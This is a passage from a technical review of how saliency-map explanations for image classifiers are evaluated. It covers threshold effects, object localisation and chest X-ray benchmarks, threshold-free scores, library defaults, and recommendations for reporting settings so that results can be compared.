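IoU peaks when the kept area matches the size of the region. A stricter threshold therefore lowers IoU for large objects and can raise it for small ones. At 75%, the perfect map scores only slightly higher than the random one.

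Keeping exactly as many features as the region contains avoids this problem, but it uses the annotation to choose the threshold. Precision and recall are then equal, so only one needs to be reported.

Boggust and colleagues warn against comparing scores across different thresholds or different saliency methods, partly because methods that highlight connected areas tend to score higher than methods that highlight scattered pixels. They recommend a fixed percentage only if the regions are similar in size, as in standardised medical images. Otherwise they prefer a threshold based on the saliency values or on the model's output. In their text experiments with integrated gradients, they added words from the highest-scoring down until the model made its original prediction with 85% confidence. A single outlier can distort a threshold based on saliency values, as in map A.

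### Object localisation

The threshold has strongly influenced research on weakly supervised object localisation, where a classifier trained only on image labels must also locate the object. The usual procedure rescales the class activation map, applies a threshold and draws a box around the largest connected area. The box counts as correct if its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argued that much of the field's reported progress was not real. Published accuracy on bird photographs had risen from 49.4% for the original class activation maps (CAM) to 62.3%, and on ImageNet from 43.6% to 48.7%. Many studies had used a fixed threshold, usually 0.2. Newer methods were designed to highlight more of the object, which changes the size of the box at such a threshold. In one picture of a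 duck, CAM highlighted mainly the face while two newer methods also highlighted the body, but the boxes differed much less in quality at each method's best threshold.

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers tested CAM and five successors on three networks and three datasets, with 30 random hyperparameter settings for each combination. They reported MaxBoxAcc, a method's accuracy at its best threshold over the whole test set, for the two datasets with annotated boxes. They used a score that covers all thresholds for OpenImages, which has exact outlines. The table gives CAM's average over the three networks and the other methods' differences from it, in percentage points.

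| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The best average gain over CAM was 0.2 points. These figures don't isolate the threshold's contribution to the earlier progress, because the new protocol also equalised the amount of annotation used for tuning and changed the training settings. The earlier accuracies also counted a prediction as correct only if its class was right, while MaxBoxAcc considers only the box. A plot of accuracy against threshold for ResNet50 on ImageNet gives cleaner evidence. The methods peaked at different thresholds but reached similar maximum accuracies, so a fixed threshold would have favoured some over others.

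A blurred spot in the centre of every picture, which uses neither the image nor the network, scored 52.5% on ImageNet and 59.7% on the bird dataset. Much of the accuracy on these datasets therefore comes from photographers placing their subjects near the centre, which is a strong reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of fidelity.

Choe and colleagues proposed a second version of the score after their paper was accepted, and *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) describes it in full. The new version averages the accuracy at required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and considers every connected area instead of only the largest. Choe and colleagues also advised against testing the checkpoint with the best localisation accuracy, because accuracy fluctuates early in training and the peak may be noise.

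The required IoU of 0.5 is a second threshold, and it can hide large differences in overlap. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that boxes with IoUs of 1% and 49.9% both count as failures. One published method scored 98.45% MaxBoxAcc on the bird photographs, which makes the dataset look solved, but its IoU was only 73.12%.

Choosing the best threshold also requires annotated test images, which a user of these methods wouldn't have. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) justifies using MaxBoxAcc by objecting to tuning the threshold on the test annotations, but MaxBoxAcc also picks the threshold from those annotations. It treats every method equally, so it is suitable for comparing maps, but it overstates the accuracy someone would get with a threshold chosen in advance.

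The comparison also depends on normalisation, because Choe and colleagues applied min-max scaling to every image before looking for a common threshold. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* showed on bird images that dividing by the maximum instead can change which method ranks first, even at the best thresholds.

### Chest X-rays

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality on the test images, and a separate group outlined the same abnormalities to set a human benchmark. The researchers trained ensembles of 30 networks and set a threshold for each abnormality using Otsu's method, which splits the scores at a natural division.

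They also tried the threshold that gave the highest average IoU on a separate validation set, which is fairer than tuning it on the test images. In the July 2022 version of their preprint, they report similar findings for both rules and call the evaluation robust to the choice of threshold.

In that version, the best combination, Grad-CAM with a DenseNet121 network, had an average IoU 26.6% lower than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%). The researchers also measured the hit rate, the share of images in which the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outlined region. It was 29.4% lower than the radiologists' (15.0% to 43.2%). Because the hit rate needs no threshold, this similar gap is better evidence than the second threshold rule that the overall gap isn't an artefact of thresholding.

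The two scores sometimes gave different results for individual abnormalities. Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists for two of them, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and consolidation, but not a significantly higher hit rate for any. In one image, a map for fluid around the lung had an IoU of 0.078 but still counted as a hit. The robustness claim therefore applies to the broad comparison with radiologists, and two threshold rules are too few to extend it to every ranking of methods or abnormalities.

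The thresholds also apply only to the saliency maps, since the radiologists drew their outlines directly, so any loss from a poor threshold counts against the saliency method. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor localisation could also come from either the network or the saliency method. Their results show that the maps are unreliable guides to where the abnormality is, but not that the maps misrepresent the networks.

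The preprint reports that the gap was largest for abnormalities that were small, had complex shapes or appeared several times in one image. The abstract of the published article (2022) mentions only size and shape.

### Scores without a threshold

Pixel average precision, the score that Choe and colleagues used for OpenImages, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds:

PxAP = Σₗ precision(τₗ) · (recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁))

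where the thresholds τₗ run from the highest to the lowest. This is the area under the precision-recall curve. In the ten-feature example, map A scores 1.0 because it ranks features 1 and 2 first. Map B ranks feature 3 between them and scores 0.83.

*MinMaxCAM* (2021) calls both PxAP and MaxBoxAcc threshold-free. The term fits PxAP better, since MaxBoxAcc still evaluates each method at a single threshold.

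For a single map, PxAP depends only on the order of the pixels' scores. But the published version pools the pixels of all the test images, so how each map is scaled can affect the result. Suppose one image has scores of 1 and 0.4 on the object and 0 on the background, while another has 1 on the object and 0.5 and 0 on the background. Each map ranks its own pixels perfectly and would score 1.0 alone. When they are pooled, the background pixel at 0.5 ranks above the object pixel at 0.4, and PxAP falls to 0.92.

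PxAP also depends on the size of the objects. A uniform map has a PxAP equal to the share of pixels that lie on objects, so a score of 50% would be good for small objects and poor for large ones. On OpenImages, the blurred central spot scored 45.8%, compared with 59.1% for CAM.

AttributionLab's weighted precision is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the region. It also needs no threshold, but it depends on the sizes of the scores. For map A, it rises from 0.58 on raw scores to 0.67 after min-max scaling, which removes more from the total outside the region than inside it. For map B, it rises from 0.33 to 0.36. If each map is clipped at its second-highest score, both get 0.31. A map that marks only one pixel, inside the region, gets a perfect score, so weighted precision needs recall or a similar measure alongside it.

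One objection to all scores of this kind is that people usually see a map at only one threshold. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, the XRAI overlays show only regions that reach the 70th percentile of activation. If that leaves about 30% of the image highlighted and the abnormality covers 3%, precision can't exceed 0.10, however well the map ranks the pixels. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* draws its boxes by applying a fixed threshold of 0.6 to Grad-CAM maps, so accuracy at 0.6 matters more to people viewing those boxes than average accuracy across thresholds.

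Choe and colleagues answer that a precision-recall curve lets users choose the threshold that suits their purpose. This helps someone designing a display, but not someone who receives the finished picture. Reporting both kinds of score is more informative. *Background-aware Classification Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports PxAP and the IoU at the best threshold, and finds similar gains over CAM on the OpenImages test set, 1.27 and 1.36 points. The two scores can disagree, though, and the display may not use the best threshold. Map A has the higher PxAP, but when both maps are cut at 0.7, map B shows the whole region plus one extra feature, while map A shows only half the region.

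## What to report so that results can be compared

Two studies can apply the same fidelity score to the same kind of network and get very different numbers. This happens with faithfulness correlation, which compares the sum of a map's values over each set of features with the drop in the network's output when that set is replaced.

The table gives average results for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs, along with maximum sensitivity (lower is better). Half of the figures come from *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the August 2026 benchmark. The other half come from *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025), which tests the pullback, a replacement for the gradient that softens the network's on-off gates during the backward pass.

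| Saliency method | Correlation, *Does Explainability Transfer?* | Correlation, Satkiewicz and colleagues | Maximum sensitivity, *Does Explainability Transfer?* | Maximum sensitivity, Satkiewicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.006 | 0.241 | 0.770 | 0.952 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.005 | 0.244 | 0.887 | 0.788 |
| GradientSHAP | −0.014 | 0.233 | 0.963 | 1.400 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.005 | 0.331 | 0.242 | 0.639 |

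GradientSHAP is a version of integrated gradients that averages over sampled references. All four methods have correlations near zero in one study and between 0.23 and 0.33 in the other. The plain gradient is more stable than integrated gradients in the benchmark but less stable in the other study.

### Two protocols compared

| Setting | *Does Explainability Transfer?* | Satkiewicz and colleagues |
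|---|---|---|
| Sign | Absolute values for every score | Absolute values for faithfulness correlation |
| Scaling | Min-max, separately for each map | Best-fitting factor for infidelity |
| Features replaced together | 224 for faithfulness correlation, 448 for a related score | Square patches for faithfulness correlation |
| Replacement value | Not stated | 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is mid-grey |

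The benchmark used only 20 sets of pixels per image, but this can't explain its near-zero averages, because random error doesn't push the correlation in one direction. If a map's sums have no relation to the falls in output, a correlation computed from 20 points has a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.23 around zero. The benchmark's standard deviations across images were 0.22 to 0.25, about what chance alone would produce. Quantus, the library both studies used, uses 100 sets by default, which would reduce this noise to about 0.10 without raising the average.

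The shape of the sets is a more likely cause. 224 pixels are only 0.45% of a 224 × 224 image. Replacing so few scattered pixels hardly changes the picture, and random sets of them tend to have similar sums. A square patch can cover part of an object, so both the sums and the falls in output vary more. Satkiewicz and colleagues chose patches because neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other. But the two studies also took their pretrained networks from different collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the patches.

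Taking absolute values can also lower the correlation. If the contributions in an additive model are negative as often as positive, and equally large, a set with large magnitudes is as likely to raise the output as to lower it, so even the exact map has an expected correlation of zero. Satkiewicz and colleagues also took absolute values but still found positive correlations, so this step can't be the whole explanation.

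Taking absolute values could change any of the benchmark's rankings for methods with signed scores. Min-max scaling can't affect its faithfulness correlation, because every set has the same size, but it can affect maximum sensitivity and sparseness, which measures how concentrated a map is. The benchmark included no other normalisation. A sweep over the size and number of sets was left to future work, and the conclusion about faithfulness correlation was limited to the tested configuration.

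The published sparseness results also suggest that some scores may not have been computed from the scaled maps. RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the model's output, had a sparseness of only 0.02 to 0.04. On the usual Gini scale, saliency values spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a sparseness of 0.33, and a smooth map that reaches both 0 and 1 should not be far below that. A sparseness near 0.03 would be normal for an unscaled RISE map with a high, almost constant background.

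In Satkiewicz and colleagues' results, the sign step and the replacement value matter most where scores are close. SmoothGrad's faithfulness correlation on ResNet-50 was 0.331 with gradients and 0.326 with pullbacks, and a different grey replacement value could easily reverse that order. The ablations they summarise in the main text vary the settings of their method, such as the number and size of its steps, but not those of the scores. On ResNet-50, repeatedly moving the input along the pullback gave an infidelity 5.5 times lower than moving it along the gradient. The fitted factor rules out a common error, a difference in units, as the cause.

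### How defaults enter a result

Quantus has an `abs` setting that takes absolute values before scoring, as well as settings for normalisation, merging channels and the replacement value. Satkiewicz and colleagues turned `abs` on for faithfulness correlation and listed this among their changes to the library's set-up, which suggests that the metric otherwise keeps signs. In the same study, they used signed values for infidelity and ordered features by magnitude for monotonicity correlation. The same map can therefore be processed differently for different metrics within one library.

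A three-feature additive model shows how much this can matter. Its features contribute 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and each perturbation removes one feature.

| Map | Scores | Correlation, signs kept | Correlation, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact map | 0.5, −0.4, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Positive scores only | 0.5, 0, 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With the switch on, the exact map scores worse than a map that ignores the second feature. Methods that never produce negative scores, such as Grad-CAM, gain an advantage unrelated to fidelity. The switch has no effect if researchers min-max scale their signed maps before passing them to the library, because no negative scores remain. So a reader can't tell from "we used Quantus" which of the two columns applies.

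The library also merges colour channels by default. Satkiewicz and colleagues turned this off, so each pixel kept three scores. A 224 × 224 image then has 150,528 features instead of 50,176, and a set of 224 features is 0.15% of the total instead of 0.45%.

Replacement values are easy to misread because their meaning depends on how the input is scaled. A value of 0 is black if pixels run from 0 to 1, and mid-grey if they run from −1 to 1. After the standard ImageNet preprocessing, which subtracts the average colour and divides by the standard deviation, 0 is the average colour.

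"Random" is equally ambiguous. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues) used Quantus's random option, which draws values between 0 and 1, on images with ImageNet preprocessing. If the replacement happened after preprocessing, the random red values covered only 124 to 182 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

### What the 2026 checklist covers

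Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for additive attribution in July 2026. They ask authors to state the model and output being explained, the features, the method's reference input and sampling, the axioms it satisfies, and its known failure modes. They also ask for a sanity check, such as testing whether the map changes when the model's weights are randomised, and at least one fidelity or stability measurement. In the fuller text, they ask for both measurements.

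Under the item on features, authors should state whether they took absolute values or normalised, clipped, smoothed or thresholded the map "before visualization". A study could meet this requirement by describing only its figures, without reporting how it processed the maps it scored. The item on fidelity and stability doesn't cover K, the step size or the tie rule. The items on reference inputs cover the saliency method, whose replacement value may differ from the one used in the score.

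The checklist's own examples omit details needed to compare results. One reports an insertion score of 0.74 for an image classifier but omits the starting image, the step size and how the sign of the saliency values was handled. The explained output is the unbounded class score, but 0.74 looks like an average probability, so it is also unclear which output the insertion curve uses.

In the other example, a credit-risk model has an infidelity of 0.012 under random noise. If the noise typically moves the predicted probability by 0.11, a map of zeros would also score 0.012.

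Two small changes to the checklist would fix most of this. The item on features could cover the processing before each score as well as before display, and the item on measurements could cover K, the steps, the tie rule and the replacement value. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, so it can still change. They also recommend Quantus as a reference implementation, which helps comparability only if authors report its settings.

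### Which scores to report together

A second score adds little if it always ranks methods in the same order as the first. Stassin and colleagues compared 14 scores on nine saliency methods and three controls: a random map, an edge filter and a bright spot in the centre. They measured agreement between scores with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that two scores rank differently. They called two scores potentially redundant if tau was above 0.9.

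Average and maximum sensitivity met this criterion on ImageNet, with a tau of 0.91 for ResNet-50 and 1.0 for VGG-16. Twelve maps form 66 pairs, so 0.91 means that the two scores ordered three pairs differently. Sparseness and complexity, which both measure how concentrated a map is, agreed even more closely. A study that reports one of two such similar scores gains more from adding a different type of score than from adding the other. But near-redundant scores can still rank the two methods a paper compares differently, as average and maximum sensitivity did for KernelSHAP and TIBAV.

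Stassin and colleagues also tested black, white and two kinds of random replacement, and report that the choice significantly affected the scores. The methods section should therefore state which replacement was used, even when the metrics are standard.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrowed a test of reliability from psychology, where researchers also measure things without a known answer. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from the class being explained (the target) and two from other classes. They counted positive scores on the target photographs and negative scores on the others as correct. Precision is the share of all positive scores that falls on the target photographs. Specificity is the share of the total score magnitude on the other photographs that comes from negative scores.

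They then used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each score ranked the saliency methods from image to image, as Tomsett and colleagues had done for perturbation curves. For precision with a ResNet-50 network, alpha was 0.88 on photographs of cats and sports cars and 0.71 across all ImageNet classes. With the smaller VGG11 network, alpha stayed below 0.6. Reliability therefore depends on the network and the images, so researchers can't assume that a value from an earlier study applies to their own.

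Fresz and colleagues recommend using several metrics, because methods that did well on one often did badly on another. B-cos networks, whose weights are designed to serve as the explanation, had high precision but specificity near 0, because they assigned almost no negative scores. Fresz and colleagues also advise evaluating the dataset, model and method together, and stating the assumptions behind the metrics. They warn that a map marking a single pixel can score perfectly on their metrics.

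Their scores need a map with its zero point intact, so they recommend no step that moves it and use division by the largest magnitude for display. Here is what other processing would do to a square of four pixels:

| Processing | Target pixels | Other pixels | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or division by the largest magnitude | 3, −1 | 1, −3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Min-max scaling | 1, 0.33 | 0.67, 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
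| Absolute values, then min-max scaling | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last row applies the normalisation from *Does Explainability Transfer?*, and reduces the precision of a fairly good map to chance.

### A minimum record

Each entry in this record prevents a particular misreading. Researchers should list the processing steps in the order they applied them, and give a separate list for any score that used a different version of the map.

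| Entry | What to record | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Channel merging | The rule, and how many scores remain | Treating a change of rule as a difference between methods |
| Sign | Kept, absolute, or negatives set to 0 | Penalising a method for correct negative scores |
| Clipping limit | Percentile or value, for each map or the whole dataset | Reading ties at the limit as equal importance |
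| Scaling | The formula, where its limits come from, and the treatment of constant maps | Mistaking a brighter map or a different unit for better fidelity |
| K | Both a count and a share | Comparing tests of very different severity |
| Tie rule | How the program orders equal scores, and how many features are tied | Crediting a method with the order of the columns in a file |
| Replacement value | A colour or value on a named scale | Confusing black, grey and the dataset mean |
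| Step size and range | Features per step, and the smallest and largest K | Comparing averages over different parts of the curve |
| Random control | The same score for random maps | Mistaking chance for partial success |
| Spread across images | Number of images, median, failures, and an interval for the difference between methods | Letting a few extreme images decide the ranking |

Papers should report K as both a pixel count and a percentage of the image, because software defaults are often counts. For example, 224 pixels are 0.45% of an ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 size, but 22% of a CIFAR-10 image.

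The simplest check for the effect of ties is to score each map twice, breaking ties in opposite orders. If the two scores differ noticeably, they partly reflect the tie rule.

Constant maps need a separate entry in the report because min-max scaling gives 0/0 for them. In a rerun for *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Grad-CAM++ produced constant maps for 78 of 100 images on a transformer called MaxViT. A program might turn these maps into zeros or skip them. If it skips them, the published average covers only the other 22 images.

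The benchmark's pointing game, a hit rate for boxes drawn around the object, shows why a random control matters. Grad-CAM scored 0.55 on one network, but a random pixel scores 0.61 because the boxes are large. Top-K overlap needs a similar correction for chance. For infidelity, the most useful control is a map of zeros.

The mean alone can rank methods in the wrong order. In the rerun on the EfficientViT-B1 network, Grad-CAM had a median maximum sensitivity of 0.89, and Grad-CAM++ had a lower, and therefore better, median of 0.71. But Grad-CAM++ had a mean of 276, compared with 1.49 for Grad-CAM, because its value on a single image was enormous.

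Papers should state the number of images behind each result. The benchmark's stated sample is 1,000 images for every score. With a standard deviation of 0.234, the standard error of an average would be 0.007, so the highest faithfulness correlation, 0.085, would be small but clearly above zero. With 50 images, the standard error would be 0.033, and chance could easily produce 0.085 somewhere among 90 results. All 22 pointing-game results for two of the networks are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images. This pattern would be very unlikely with 1,000 images, so some results may come from a smaller sample.

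A sensitivity score also needs the size of the input change, the number of altered inputs and whatever the program divides by.

### Testing the ranking over a grid

Readers can use a full record to see which settings produced a ranking, but not whether the ranking depends on them. Researchers can check this with a grid test, repeating the comparison for several normalisations and values of K and counting how often the ranking holds.

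The grid below compares maps A and B from the ten-feature example. Each cell gives the model's output for map A, then map B, when only the top K features remain. The last three rows use those features' scaled scores as soft-mask values.

| Normalisation | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary mask | 0.300 / 0.200 | 0.500 / 0.350 | 0.510 / 0.650 | 0.530 / 0.750 | 0.560 / 0.830 |
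| Division by the maximum | 0.300 / 0.200 | 0.340 / 0.335 | 0.342 / 0.575 | 0.345 / 0.645 | 0.349 / 0.693 |
| Clipping at the second-highest score, then min-max | 0.300 / 0.200 | 0.500 / 0.350 | 0.509 / 0.613 | 0.524 / 0.688 | 0.543 / 0.738 |
| Sum scaling | 0.144 / 0.036 | 0.163 / 0.061 | 0.164 / 0.105 | 0.166 / 0.117 | 0.168 / 0.126 |

Map A leads in 11 of the 20 cells, but that count doesn't show the clear pattern in the table. Map A leads at K = 1 and K = 2 under every normalisation. From K = 3 onwards, map B leads except under sum scaling, which makes map B's mask much dimmer than map A's. If the grid had included only K = 1 and K = 2, map A would have led in every cell. Researchers should therefore fix the grid before they see any results, and publish the whole table along with the count.

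The grid should also leave out cells whose results can't differ. Division by the maximum, min-max scaling and sum scaling with a positive sum all keep the features in the same order, so counting them as three confirmations of a deletion result would make a fragile ranking look stable. For deletion, the useful variations are those that can change the order: the rule for merging channels, the sign step, clipping that creates ties, and the block size if the test removes blocks.

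Each cell needs a confidence interval for the difference between two methods, as well as the direction of the difference. Satkiewicz and colleagues did this when comparing pullbacks with gradients. They computed the difference for each image, drew 10,000 random samples of the images with replacement, and took the middle 95% of the average differences. Across three networks, four explanation procedures and five scores, pullbacks did better in 46 of 60 comparisons and worse in seven, and the other seven intervals included zero. A grid test would also vary how the maps are processed. Because all the cells use the same images, agreement in 46 cells is weaker evidence than agreement in 46 separate experiments.

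A grid test is usually practical, because one perturbation curve covers every K and the raw maps only have to be computed once. Testing four methods with three ways of ordering the features and 20 levels of K on 200 images takes 48,000 runs of the model. Saving the raw maps matters most for slow methods. Occlusion, which hides one part of the image at a time, took 11 seconds per image in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which would be about 37 minutes for 200 images. Sensitivity tests take more compute because they also need maps for the altered inputs.

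### A sample methods paragraph

This paragraph describes an imaginary study and contains every entry in the minimum record, as well as a grid test:

> We compared integrated gradients (black reference, 100 steps) with the gradient multiplied by the input, on a ResNet-50 network and 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images of 224 × 224 pixels. Both methods explained the score of the predicted class before the softmax. For scoring, we summed each pixel's three channel scores, kept the signs, and did not clip or rescale the maps. We ranked the 50,176 pixels from highest to lowest score and broke ties at random (seed 0). Ties affected at most 0.2% of the pixels in any image, and no map was constant. The deletion test replaced pixels with the ImageNet mean colour (124, 116, 104 on a scale of 0 to 255) in steps of 448 pixels (0.89%), from 0 to 25,088 pixels (50%), and recorded the class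 probability after each step. We report the mean and median area under the curve, the same values for five random orders per image, and a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference between the methods on the same images. We repeated the test with signed and absolute scores, mean-colour and blurred replacements, and a maximum of 12.5%, 25% or 50% of pixels replaced. Integrated gradients did better in 10 of these 12 combinations. In the other two, which used absolute scores and a maximum of 12.5%, the interval included zero. For the figures only, we took absolute values, clipped each map at its 99th percentile and applied min-max scaling.

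A study that uses a library should add its version number and every default it changed.

### One fixed standard or full disclosure

The case for a single standard is that it makes results from different papers comparable and leaves researchers less room to pick settings that favour their own method. Satkiewicz and colleagues, for example, particularly emphasise infidelity and Focus, the share of positive scores that falls on the target photographs in a mosaic. Pullbacks did better in all 12 comparisons on each of these scores, but had mixed results on the two correlation scores. They argue that infidelity suits images because neighbouring pixels act together, and they may well be right. But a reader can't tell whether they settled on this argument before seeing the results, and a standard set in advance would remove that doubt.

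Using one fixed protocol removes differences between settings, but it can also build the same error into every comparison. *Does Explainability Transfer?* argues that inconsistent settings cause many of the field's conflicting findings and that a fixed protocol removes the problem. Its protocol took absolute values for all 13 methods, which treats the methods identically but puts those with informative signs at a disadvantage. If the field had adopted the paper's settings for faithfulness correlation, it would have standardised a test that hardly distinguishes between methods.

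A scoring standard also can't fix differences in how people implement the saliency methods. In the same benchmark, the average maximum sensitivity of Grad-CAM on one transformer was 1.94 with a public library and 0.27 with the researchers' own minimal version.

Disclosure alone does not make results comparable, because two fully documented studies may still have no setting in common. Readers can then see why the numbers differ, but they can't tell which method is better.

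A workable compromise is to fix a small reference test for each type of score and let researchers add the tests their task requires. The deletion test could specify the merging rule, sign step, replacement colour, step size and range, and the infidelity test could use raw maps in the method's own units. A medical study could add a test at the K its display uses. Researchers should report the reference and task-specific results separately, because averaging them would again hide the settings.

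Publishing the raw maps would help more than any choice of standard. With the raw maps and the model, other researchers can apply a new normalisation or a different K years later. They can't do this with published scores alone or with maps that are already clipped and scaled.
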